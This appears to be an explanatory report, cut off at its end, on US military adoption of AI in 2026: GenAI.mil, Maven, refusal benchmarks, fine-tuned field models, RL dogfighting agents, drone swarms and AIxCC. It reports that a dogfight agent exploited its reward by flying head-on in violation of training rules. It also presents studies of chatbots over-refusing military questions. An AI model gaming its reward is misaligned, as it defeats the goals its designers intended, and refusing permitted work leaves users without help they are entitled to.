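Most defence staff who use a language model at work use a commercial one that has not been trained on classified information. Officials choose the model, its developer adjusts it, and engineers install it on a government network and connect it to documents and other software. The model must later be replaced with a newer version. It may change a lot or hardly at all during this process, and outsiders often can't tell which.

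### GenAI.mil from Gemini to Grok

The Department of Defense launched its GenAI.mil portal on December 9, 2025, with a military version of Google's Gemini as the only model. Hegseth's launch memo opened it to all service members, civilian staff and contractors for tasks such as research and writing (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). A pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). By February 2026, five of the six military services had made the portal their main AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*).

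ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined the portal later, on August 31, 2026. The Pentagon had signed an agreement for Grok around the time of the launch, and work on a version of ChatGPT had begun in February. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but the department's dispute with the company ended that plan.

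The Department of War had just 80,000 AI users in December, Emil Michael said in remarks that DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June. GenAI.mil passed one million users in two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and had 1.7 million by the end of August. It had more than 2 million users in a single week in September, according to Graham's (2026) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

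These figures don't show how much people use the portal. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". But in May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) had reported totals of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per person in just over five months, or roughly two a week, so daily use can't have been typical before then. The September figure suggests more regular use, which the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may partly explain.

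### What changes between the public and military versions

Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who called preparing a model for GenAI.mil "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment in which the model runs. The NSA looks for ways attackers could get into it or the model could get out. An OpenAI official had expected ChatGPT Mil to arrive in early July, but it arrived about two months later.

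All three models on the portal are approved for controlled unclassified information. ChatGPT Mil runs in a government cloud, separate from the commercial service, and OpenAI doesn't use the data there to train its public or commercial models. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls it a "custom version" with safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". Particle News, an aggregator summarising a Reuters report, says that OpenAI relaxed many of its standard limits on users.

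OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it retrained the model or only changed its standing instructions and filters. At the launch, the Department of War promised "a familiar commercial experience" with chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, which suggests the main difference is where the model runs. Anthropic described larger changes in Claude Gov, its 2025 version for national security agencies. It said the model refused less often when working with classified material and better understood intelligence documents and the languages that matter to analysts.

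GenAI.mil relies at least partly on document look-up to handle military vocabulary and policy. Users can upload their own files, and the CDAO is connecting the portal, starting with Gemini, to more than 50,000 defence policy documents from an older search tool called GAMECHANGER.

Some military models can use information from the web. GenAI.mil offers a controlled form of web search, and Gemini can base its answers on stored Google results. Some users worried that those results would bring in unreliable material, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. On a classified network, the model can draw only on its training and the documents the agency has loaded there.

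A model on a classified network is also a fixed version, so earlier tests of it remain valid, but any faults they missed persist. A model with fixed weights can still answer the same question differently, because a chatbot usually picks at random among the likelier next tokens. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day, it suggested different military uses. They consider this inconsistency a major concern for military applications.

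### What users still can't do

Staff can choose among several models on one portal, depending on the task. One defence official told Nextgov that they preferred Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work on text. Other users find the service too limited. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent in September that they could do as much in 20 minutes with it as in four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to their other programs or email inbox, or build agents with it.

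That last complaint seems to conflict with the department's numbers. In May it claimed that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", and in July Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, put the number of custom agents at more than 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The department may be counting any chatbot with saved instructions and files as an agent, while the official who complained probably meant software that can carry out work in other programs, which would save much more time.

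GenAI.mil is meant for non-combat work, and suggested uses include reconciling supply records, drafting transport requirements and planning disaster relief. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they didn't want the models used in combat, and OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT needs a good connection and a lot of computing power. Stanley wants to take the portal to higher classification levels, where it would be harder to separate paperwork from operations.

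### The agreements of May 1, 2026

Eight companies agreed to put their technology on the Department of War's classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Some reports list seven, including Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). The department's first press release, on May 1, also listed seven, and the department announced Oracle's agreement a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The updated release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight, as does *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), in which the Office of Senator Warren questions how the department will use the tools.

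The agreements cover networks for Secret information and the more restricted networks known as Impact Level 7. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still settling contract details, so the agreements were less final than the announcement implied. The department gave no prices and did not say when the models would become available.

Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply frontier models, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the clouds to run them, and Nvidia and Reflection supply open-weight models. Michael said the aim was to avoid relying on "any one partner", as the department had relied on Anthropic on these networks.

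Stanley told a conference in September that he would pay for a licence instead of owning the software, which leaves development to the company, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

### Language models inside Maven

The Maven Smart System is an example of how general language models can become part of military operations. It gathers data from drones, satellites, radar and documents onto one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the images, and people check the labels. An operator can then compare the aircraft or weapons available for a strike by distance, fuel and time, and order the strike in the same program. The language models mostly help people ask questions about this information and use it.

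Palantir connects commercial models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes several tools, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads answers questions about files a user uploads. Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. Another tool helps officials search the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies.

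A language model can also look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections over time, or suggest courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, gets several plans, and starts to carry out one of them from the same screen. The demonstration used a made-up scenario to show planned features, so it shows more about what Palantir hoped to build than about what soldiers do now.

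It is uncertain how much language models speed up targeting. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published test separates the effect of language models from that of computer vision.

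The best-documented gain came from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Palantir did not announce that it would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so computer vision and data merging probably produced most of the gain. These figures don't measure how often the targets were correct.

Claude was the first frontier model on those networks and ran Maven's language tools until the dispute with Anthropic. Michael said in September that Maven had moved to other suppliers months earlier. He said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He gave no measurements, and the department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so his comments are weak evidence about the models' quality. The move still shows that the department could replace a model embedded in an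 operational system within months. Palantir says its software works with many models, which would have made the switch easier.

Maven's uses are also spreading beyond targeting, to logistics, supplies and budgets. Stanley told Defense One that the war with Iran exposed the need for a better way to plan operations around the munitions expected to be available over 90 days. Language models are well suited to some of this work, and mistakes in it are usually easier to correct than a mistaken strike.

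### How often ordinary models refuse

Public chatbots decline many requests about weapons and violence because their developers can't tell a soldier from a criminal. Three studies from 2026 measured how much this affects military questions and found very different results.

| Study | What the models had to do | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner AI (a vendor) | Answer 221 questions chosen as likely to be refused | 25.8% (DeepSeek R1) | 98.2% (Amazon Nova 2 Lite) |
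| WARBENCH | Recommend actions in 136 scenarios from past conflicts | 0.7% (Qwen3.5-4B) | 18.4% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| ARMOR 2025 | Answer 519 multiple-choice questions on military rules | None | 1.7% |

EdgeRunner AI sells language models to the military, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary ones refuse too much. Its paper *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on realistic questions that US Army veterans wrote and expected models to consider unsafe. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 60.3%. Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Opus each refused 45.1% and evaded about another 13% with a vague answer or a change of subject.

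The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates are much higher than a soldier would see in everyday work. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) errs toward too few refusals, because it removed violent wording from its questions and offered three answers to choose from. It covered the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Models rarely refused, but when they did, the question tended to concern a serious matter, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the refusals.

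The scenarios in *WARBENCH* come closer to planning an operation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew them from wars since 1945 and removed the names of countries. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, though the violence was comparable. This suggests the refusals had more to do with how sensitive the subject was than with the harm an answer might do.

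Li and colleagues also checked whether the recommended actions were lawful. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the scenarios, and its recommendations complied with the law of war 92% of the time. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, refused almost nothing, but its recommendations complied only 38.5% of the time. A model that rarely refuses may therefore give poor legal advice. The scores warrant some caution because three language models did the judging, including two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, though they used checklists written by military lawyers.

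All three studies tested publicly available models. Neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers appear to have published refusal rates for ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government or the military version of Gemini, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies have reduced refusals.

### Small models for use in the field

A soldier can't rely on a distant data centre if an enemy can destroy it or jam the connection. EdgeRunner AI therefore made a model small enough to run on a powerful laptop. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, then one of the best commercial models.

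The tests covered infantry work, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The small model did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The team counted the other seven as ties and called the overall result parity.

"Parity" overstates the results, because a test with few questions can miss a large difference. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on cyber operations and 32% more on combat medicine, yet both counted as ties. It made 27% fewer errors on infantry questions, which also counted as a tie. The small model's clearest success was on general military knowledge, where it made 5% fewer errors and 5,000 questions allowed a more precise comparison. EdgeRunner keeps the questions private, though military staff and civil servants can ask to audit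 them. Commercial models have improved a great deal since GPT-5.

Military training barely changed how often the model refused to answer. In EdgeRunner AI's later study, gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and the version with military training refused 96.7%. The company then altered the model to refuse less, which cut the rate to 29.0% but lowered its scores on other military tasks by about 2% on average. The refusal test checked only whether the model answered, so some of the new answers may be wrong, and a confident wrong answer about explosives could be worse than a refusal.

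### Why armies want open weights

EdgeRunner AI could make these changes because OpenAI had published the weights. In November 2024, Scale AI similarly introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine and the law of war. Meta had just changed its rules to let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

The main attraction of open models for an army is that no supplier can withdraw or change its copy. The army can run the model on a ship, in a vehicle or on a classified network without asking anyone's permission. It can also retrain the model when doctrine changes and examine its internal calculations for hidden faults. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models improve safety and security, according to TechSpot. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, and inspecting billions of weights is still a poor way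 to predict what a model will do.

Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its Nemotron models, which it designed to run agents. Reflection AI, which Nvidia backs, hadn't released any model when it reached its agreement, so the department was betting on the company's staff and plans. The Army had been running open models in CamoGPT since 2024, but without department-wide agreements with their developers. Michael called open-source suppliers "a new effort" for the department.

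An army that downloads a model needs its own engineers or a contractor to fix faults, install updates and keep the model running on new hardware, work that a company would otherwise do. The army also loses the developer's monitoring for misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice, for example, a user who keeps asking for personal details about a former partner. With a private copy, the army must do this monitoring itself, as it must on a classified network.

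Safety training may also weaken when engineers adapt a model to small devices. To save memory, they often store each of its weights in fewer bits. Li and colleagues tested the effect on three small models. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the law of war from 31.0% to 7.5%. The other two models also lost more than half of their compliance, which fell more steeply than the general quality of their decisions.

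EdgeRunner 20B also stores many of its weights as 4-bit numbers. It is several times larger than the models in that test, and OpenAI released the original in the same format, so the compression may degrade it much less. But none of the company's four military test sets is specifically about the law of war. An army that retrains or compresses a model would need to retest the model's legal judgement, even if its military knowledge has improved.

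## Military research on autonomous aircraft, swarms and cyber defence

If armed forces want a program that can win a dogfight, or a group of drones that can hunt a tank while an enemy jams their radios, they have to pay for the research themselves, because consumers don't need either. They also pay for research on finding and repairing software flaws, but companies want that too, and general-purpose models have become very good at it since 2025.

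### Training an agent to dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16s. In August 2020 the winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in the simulator.

Heron used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The simulator divides a fight into short steps, and the same four things happen at each step:

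1. The agent receives the state, which includes its own speed, height and direction and the opponent's position.
2. A neural network turns the state into probabilities for different actions, meaning movements of the stick, rudder and throttle, and the agent picks one.
3. The simulator calculates where both aircraft will be a moment later.
4. The agent receives a reward, a number that might be positive for holding the opponent in its gunsight and strongly negative for hitting the ground.

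The training program then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. It tries to maximise the average value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a kill ten seconds away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 30 seconds away for only 5%. Designers therefore have to match γ to the length of the fight, or the agent will neglect manoeuvres that pay off late.

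An agent may need millions of simulated fights to learn, but it can complete them quickly because the simulator runs faster than real time and many copies can run at once. Designers often have the agent fight earlier versions of itself to keep the opposition challenging.

The agent learns only what the reward encourages. Heron's agent often flew straight at its opponent and fired at close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. It also received the opponent's exact position at all times, while the human pilot had to look for the agent's aircraft through a virtual reality headset. The 5–0 score therefore showed how well the agent could aim and manoeuvre, but not how well it would fight with only what a pilot can see.

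### From the simulator to the aircraft

An agent that has mastered a simulator may have learned to exploit errors in the simulation. A real aircraft responds slightly later than the model predicts, flies through turbulence and carries imperfect sensors. Engineers can prepare the agent by randomly varying the wind, the aircraft's weight and the control delays during training. The agent then copes with a wider range of conditions, but it usually performs somewhat worse in any one of them than an agent trained only for that condition.

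ACE's developers first loaded AI agents into a real aircraft in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft was the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified for experiments. Within a year, agents were flying it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

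| Date | Aircraft | What the agent did | Its information about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Beat a human pilot 5–0 | Perfect |
| December 2022 | X-62A | Flew a real aircraft for the first time in ACE | Perfect |
| 2023 | X-62A | Fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 | Perfect |
| April 2026 | X-62A | Made 27 intercepts of a T-38 trainer in eight flights | Live infrared sensor |
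| July 2026 | Standard F-16 with an added kit | Flew between a human pilot's take-off and landing | No target reported |

Engineers can't check a neural network's response to every possible state, so they put simpler safeguards around it. The X-62A's computer hands control back to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds set flight limits. Pilots also stay on board to monitor the AI. In the newer F-16s, a pilot can switch between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch", according to DARPA (2026). An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over, so its automatic safeguards have to be much more dependable.

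By September 2026, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to extend this to fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA has invested more than $132 million in AIR, according to Aerospace America.

Distance makes the learning problem harder. A long-range missile can take a minute to arrive, and with the settings in the example above, a hit after a minute would count for only 0.2% of its value. Designers need to set γ closer to 1 or give smaller rewards along the way. The agent also has to act on uncertain sensor readings instead of known positions. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* describes how the aircraft's agent used a live infrared sensor in April. The agent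 was following one trainer aircraft, which is much easier than fighting several opponents that are jamming and deceiving its sensors. Still, the test means that Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July, slightly overstated the change from earlier work when he told Aerospace America that all previous research by DARPA and the Air Force had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences.

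AIR's agents will start with dogfights, then face single opponents at growing distances, then fly two against two and finally four against four. Valpiani said a new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four against four. DARPA plans to pass the agents to the Air Force's uncrewed fighters once the programme ends. One of the programme's contracts, with the company STR, runs through 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025). The first of those fighters will therefore probably fly with other software.

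### Uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force calls these fighters Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) and intends them to fly alongside piloted jets. It awarded the first production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*).

The Air Force is buying the software that flies the missions separately from the aircraft, which should make the software easier to replace later. It chose six companies to work on it, according to Ryan's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (2026). At the end of September it was close to picking a supplier, according to Shephard's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

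In October an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to one of Anduril's prototype aircraft in flight, and the aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. A pilot flying one jet can't also steer another by hand. A short order also needs far less radio traffic than continuous remote control, and the aircraft can keep following it if the enemy jams later orders.

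Anduril's prototype fired its first missile in July and General Atomics' in November, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Earlier flights had checked that General Atomics' aircraft precisely executed "operator commands", according to an Air Force release quoted in Rogoway (2026), *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. This suggests that a person, not the software, ordered the November shot.

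### Designing a swarm

The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another instead of each taking orders from its own operator. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project tests such systems at quarterly events called Crucibles. Competitors had to fly at least four small drones at once, with poor communications, and control drones from more than one manufacturer, according to *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Successful packages of drones, software and tactics should be ready for combat units within 90 days. The CDAO chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the June event, according to Jamison's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026).

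Small drones have little room or power for a computer, and a $3,000 drone can't carry a data-centre chip that costs ten times as much. A language model with 8 billion weights needs 4 GB of memory even at 4 bits per weight, while an image-recognition network with 10 million weights needs only 10 MB at 8 bits. Delay also matters, because a drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 80 metres if a model takes two seconds to answer.

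Jamming disrupts both communication and navigation. If one computer assigns every target, an enemy can stop the whole swarm by cutting that computer off from the drones. Swarm Forge therefore asks for decentralised control. For example, each drone could estimate its time to reach a target and share the estimate with its neighbours, and the drone with the shortest time would go. If a radio link failed, two drones might choose the same target, but the attack would continue.

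Without GPS, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its measured accelerations. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put it 18 metres off course after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten, because the position error grows with the square of the time. The drone can correct this drift by comparing camera images of the ground with stored images, though this works less well over water or in smoke.

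An adaptive enemy may disguise its vehicles or change its jamming once it has seen the drones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) describes a requirement for "in-field learning", which would let a swarm adjust its confidence threshold for labelling an object as a target. Lowering the threshold would identify more disguised tanks but also mislabel more tractors as targets. A swarm that changes its own settings is also harder to test beforehand, and could be hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09's requirement for new tests after software changes.

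General language models have had a small role in this work. In a separate drone swarm contest, OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into instructions for the drones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google reached the next stage of the same $100 million contest but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review.

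### What the armed forces have fielded

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, announced in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to deter China. Several of the chosen drones repeatedly failed tests, according to DroneXL (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026).

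DAWG had $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the following year, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Congress had not approved the money by mid-October, when an official announced that a new task force in Special Operations Command would absorb DAWG, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. Three organisations have run the work in little more than a year.

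| Effort | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deliveries to Central Command, which covers the Middle East | More than 1,300 one-way attack drones, 100 uncrewed vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems |
| Drone Dominance, a contest to supply cheap attack drones | 30,000 drones ordered, with deliveries under way by June, and 60,000 more planned |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | In production and flying with an experimental unit in Nevada |
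| Swarm Forge | Demonstrations and follow-on contracts |

The Central Command figures come from ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), and the Drone Dominance order from Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. They show that the Pentagon can now buy drones in bulk, but not how many can find targets or cooperate without an operator. In January the Congressional Research Service (2026) judged that swarming would probably need further advances in AI or communications. That month the military blew up an inflatable tank in what officials called the first armed swarm demonstration on American soil, but a demonstration against a dummy target falls far short of using swarms in regular service.

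### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) paid teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It ran from 2023 to 2025 and narrowed 42 teams to seven. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final, in which the systems worked on their own for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models.

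The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of them by hand so that they would not already be in a language model's training data. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, such as by crashing the program, and up to six for a repair that kept the program working. Slow submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score.

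Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older method that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. A language model can read the code and suggest inputs that reach parts the fuzzer has missed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, third-placed Theori relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, and its leader said the system would still work without its other parts.

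Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found and 68% of the total, although DARPA in one place gives 68% as the share of identified flaws. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful submission as a task, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That is still a reasonable price for a serious flaw, but it excludes the cost of building the systems.

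All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source. In follow-up work that ended in March 2026, they found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But operators of power, water and other critical systems have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators.

### General models catch up

Frontier models can now do much of this work with less specialised tools. Anthropic tested its models on 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules, often without crashing. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code and none by guiding a fuzzer.

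The test favoured code review, because fuzzers mostly detect crashes. Newer models had also memorised many of the older bugs during training. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five, so the improvement was real but smaller than in the main scores.

Models have also found flaws in widely used software on a much larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model adapted for security, reproduced 1,726 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied American firms with early access to a Claude Mythos model. Their disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian firms without access, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly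 as before.

AIxCC's competitors argue that their tools are cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or more on Claude to search a large program. But costs vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the security firm Echo spent $303 with Claude Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to search three small software packages. The models agreed on only one of 121 possible flaws, so a defender who uses one model may miss what an attacker finds with another.

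### How the research differs from a company's

DARPA's programmes run for a limited time and its managers serve fixed terms, usually a few years, whereas a technology company can fund a line of research for as long as it likes. Valpiani left in July 2026, the month of AIR's first flight, though his deputy stayed to provide continuity. The turnover brings in new ideas, but a project can lose its strongest supporter just as it begins to work.

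Prize contests let the Pentagon compare working systems before it commits to a large order. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) awarded more than $29 million in prizes, according to DARPA. In the Drone Dominance program, the main prize is the order. Competitors in August had to deliver 120 armed drones within about five weeks and fly some of them against counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Commercial drone makers plan for bad weather and careless users, but rarely for someone trying to shoot their products down. Commercial cybersecurity developers do plan for attacks, because they face hostile opponents every day.

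Cybersecurity firms can learn from plenty of real code and attacks, and a self-driving car company can record every trip. Air combat between modern fighters is rare, so developers depend on simulators and a few expensive flights. DARPA had AIxCC's cyber defence systems released publicly, but it wouldn't tell Aerospace America which contractors had built AIR's air combat agents.

### Will specialised systems last?

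Cyber defence provides the best evidence that general models will displace specialised military AI. General models improved faster than a two-year government programme could, partly because companies already wanted models that work well with code. Specialised tools are still useful alongside them. Echo used its own software to direct the search and check the results, and Trail of Bits had to build a new system for medical devices, whose software often comes without readable source code.

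Flying is harder for a general model to take over. An onboard computer must correct the controls several times a second, which a small network trained for that purpose can do. Companies also have little reason to collect air combat data. Chips will improve, but an aircraft, like a soldier in the field, can't rely on its link to a data centre.

General models could still take over much of the work of building the specialised ones. Zhang and colleagues found that one AIxCC finalist used AI to write more than 90% of its system's code. Models have since become much better at programming. For aircraft, the most likely arrangement is that a small trained network flies the plane, while general models write its simulators and turn a pilot's spoken orders into instructions it can follow.

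## Testing and approval before use

Before a model runs on a US military network, officials must approve the computer system around it, and testers should check whether the model does its job. The NSA and the national laboratories also test commercial models to learn how much those models could help a hacker or a weapons builder.

### From security approval to monitoring

Officials grant an authority to operate through a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. Engineers first rate how much harm would follow if the system's data leaked, changed or became unavailable. The rating determines which security controls the system needs, from a government catalogue of more than 1,000. The controls cover, for example, who can log in, what the system records and how soon staff install updates. An assessor tests the controls and lists the failures, and a senior official decides whether to accept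 the remaining risk. Approvals have traditionally lasted up to three years.

Few language models go through this whole process from the beginning. Officials have usually already approved the cloud where the model will run, and the new system inherits many of the cloud's controls. That gives a large head start to any company that owns an approved cloud or works with one.

In September 2025 the department announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automated checks throughout a system's life and less on periodic paperwork. This suits software that changes every few weeks. But both procedures assess security, so a chatbot that invents its sources could pass either one.

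| Step | What officials check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation | Logins, encryption, records, updates and network connections | Wrong answers and unwanted refusals |
| Developmental testing | Whether the system meets its written requirements | Situations that the requirements left out |
| Operational testing | Whether ordinary troops can do their work with it in realistic conditions | Rare failures, and changes made after the test |
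| Monitoring | Faults, attacks and misuse during service | Wrong answers that no user notices |

Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a model fails a proportion p of tasks, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tasks can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but needs 3,000 tasks without a failure to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. The tasks must also resemble real use, and each new version of the model needs its own test. To meet Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, testers would have to automate most of this work.

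The Pentagon has fewer independent testers than it used to. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it did not want the armed services to be the only judges of their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated other work and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services have their own test organisations, but those are part of the same services that want the programmes to succeed.

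The office mainly oversees large weapons programmes, so it probably would not have overseen a workplace chatbot anyway. The cuts matter more for autonomous aircraft and targeting software. Congress has since ordered the department to write a standard method for assessing AI models, due in June 2027.

Monitoring may be the weakest step, since some project officials in the Government Accountability Office's October survey didn't know whether anyone would do it.

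### Executive Order 14409

None of these steps measures how much harm a malicious user could do with a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), addresses one such harm, hacking. It gave the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't count as one.

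The order sets up a voluntary procedure for developers:

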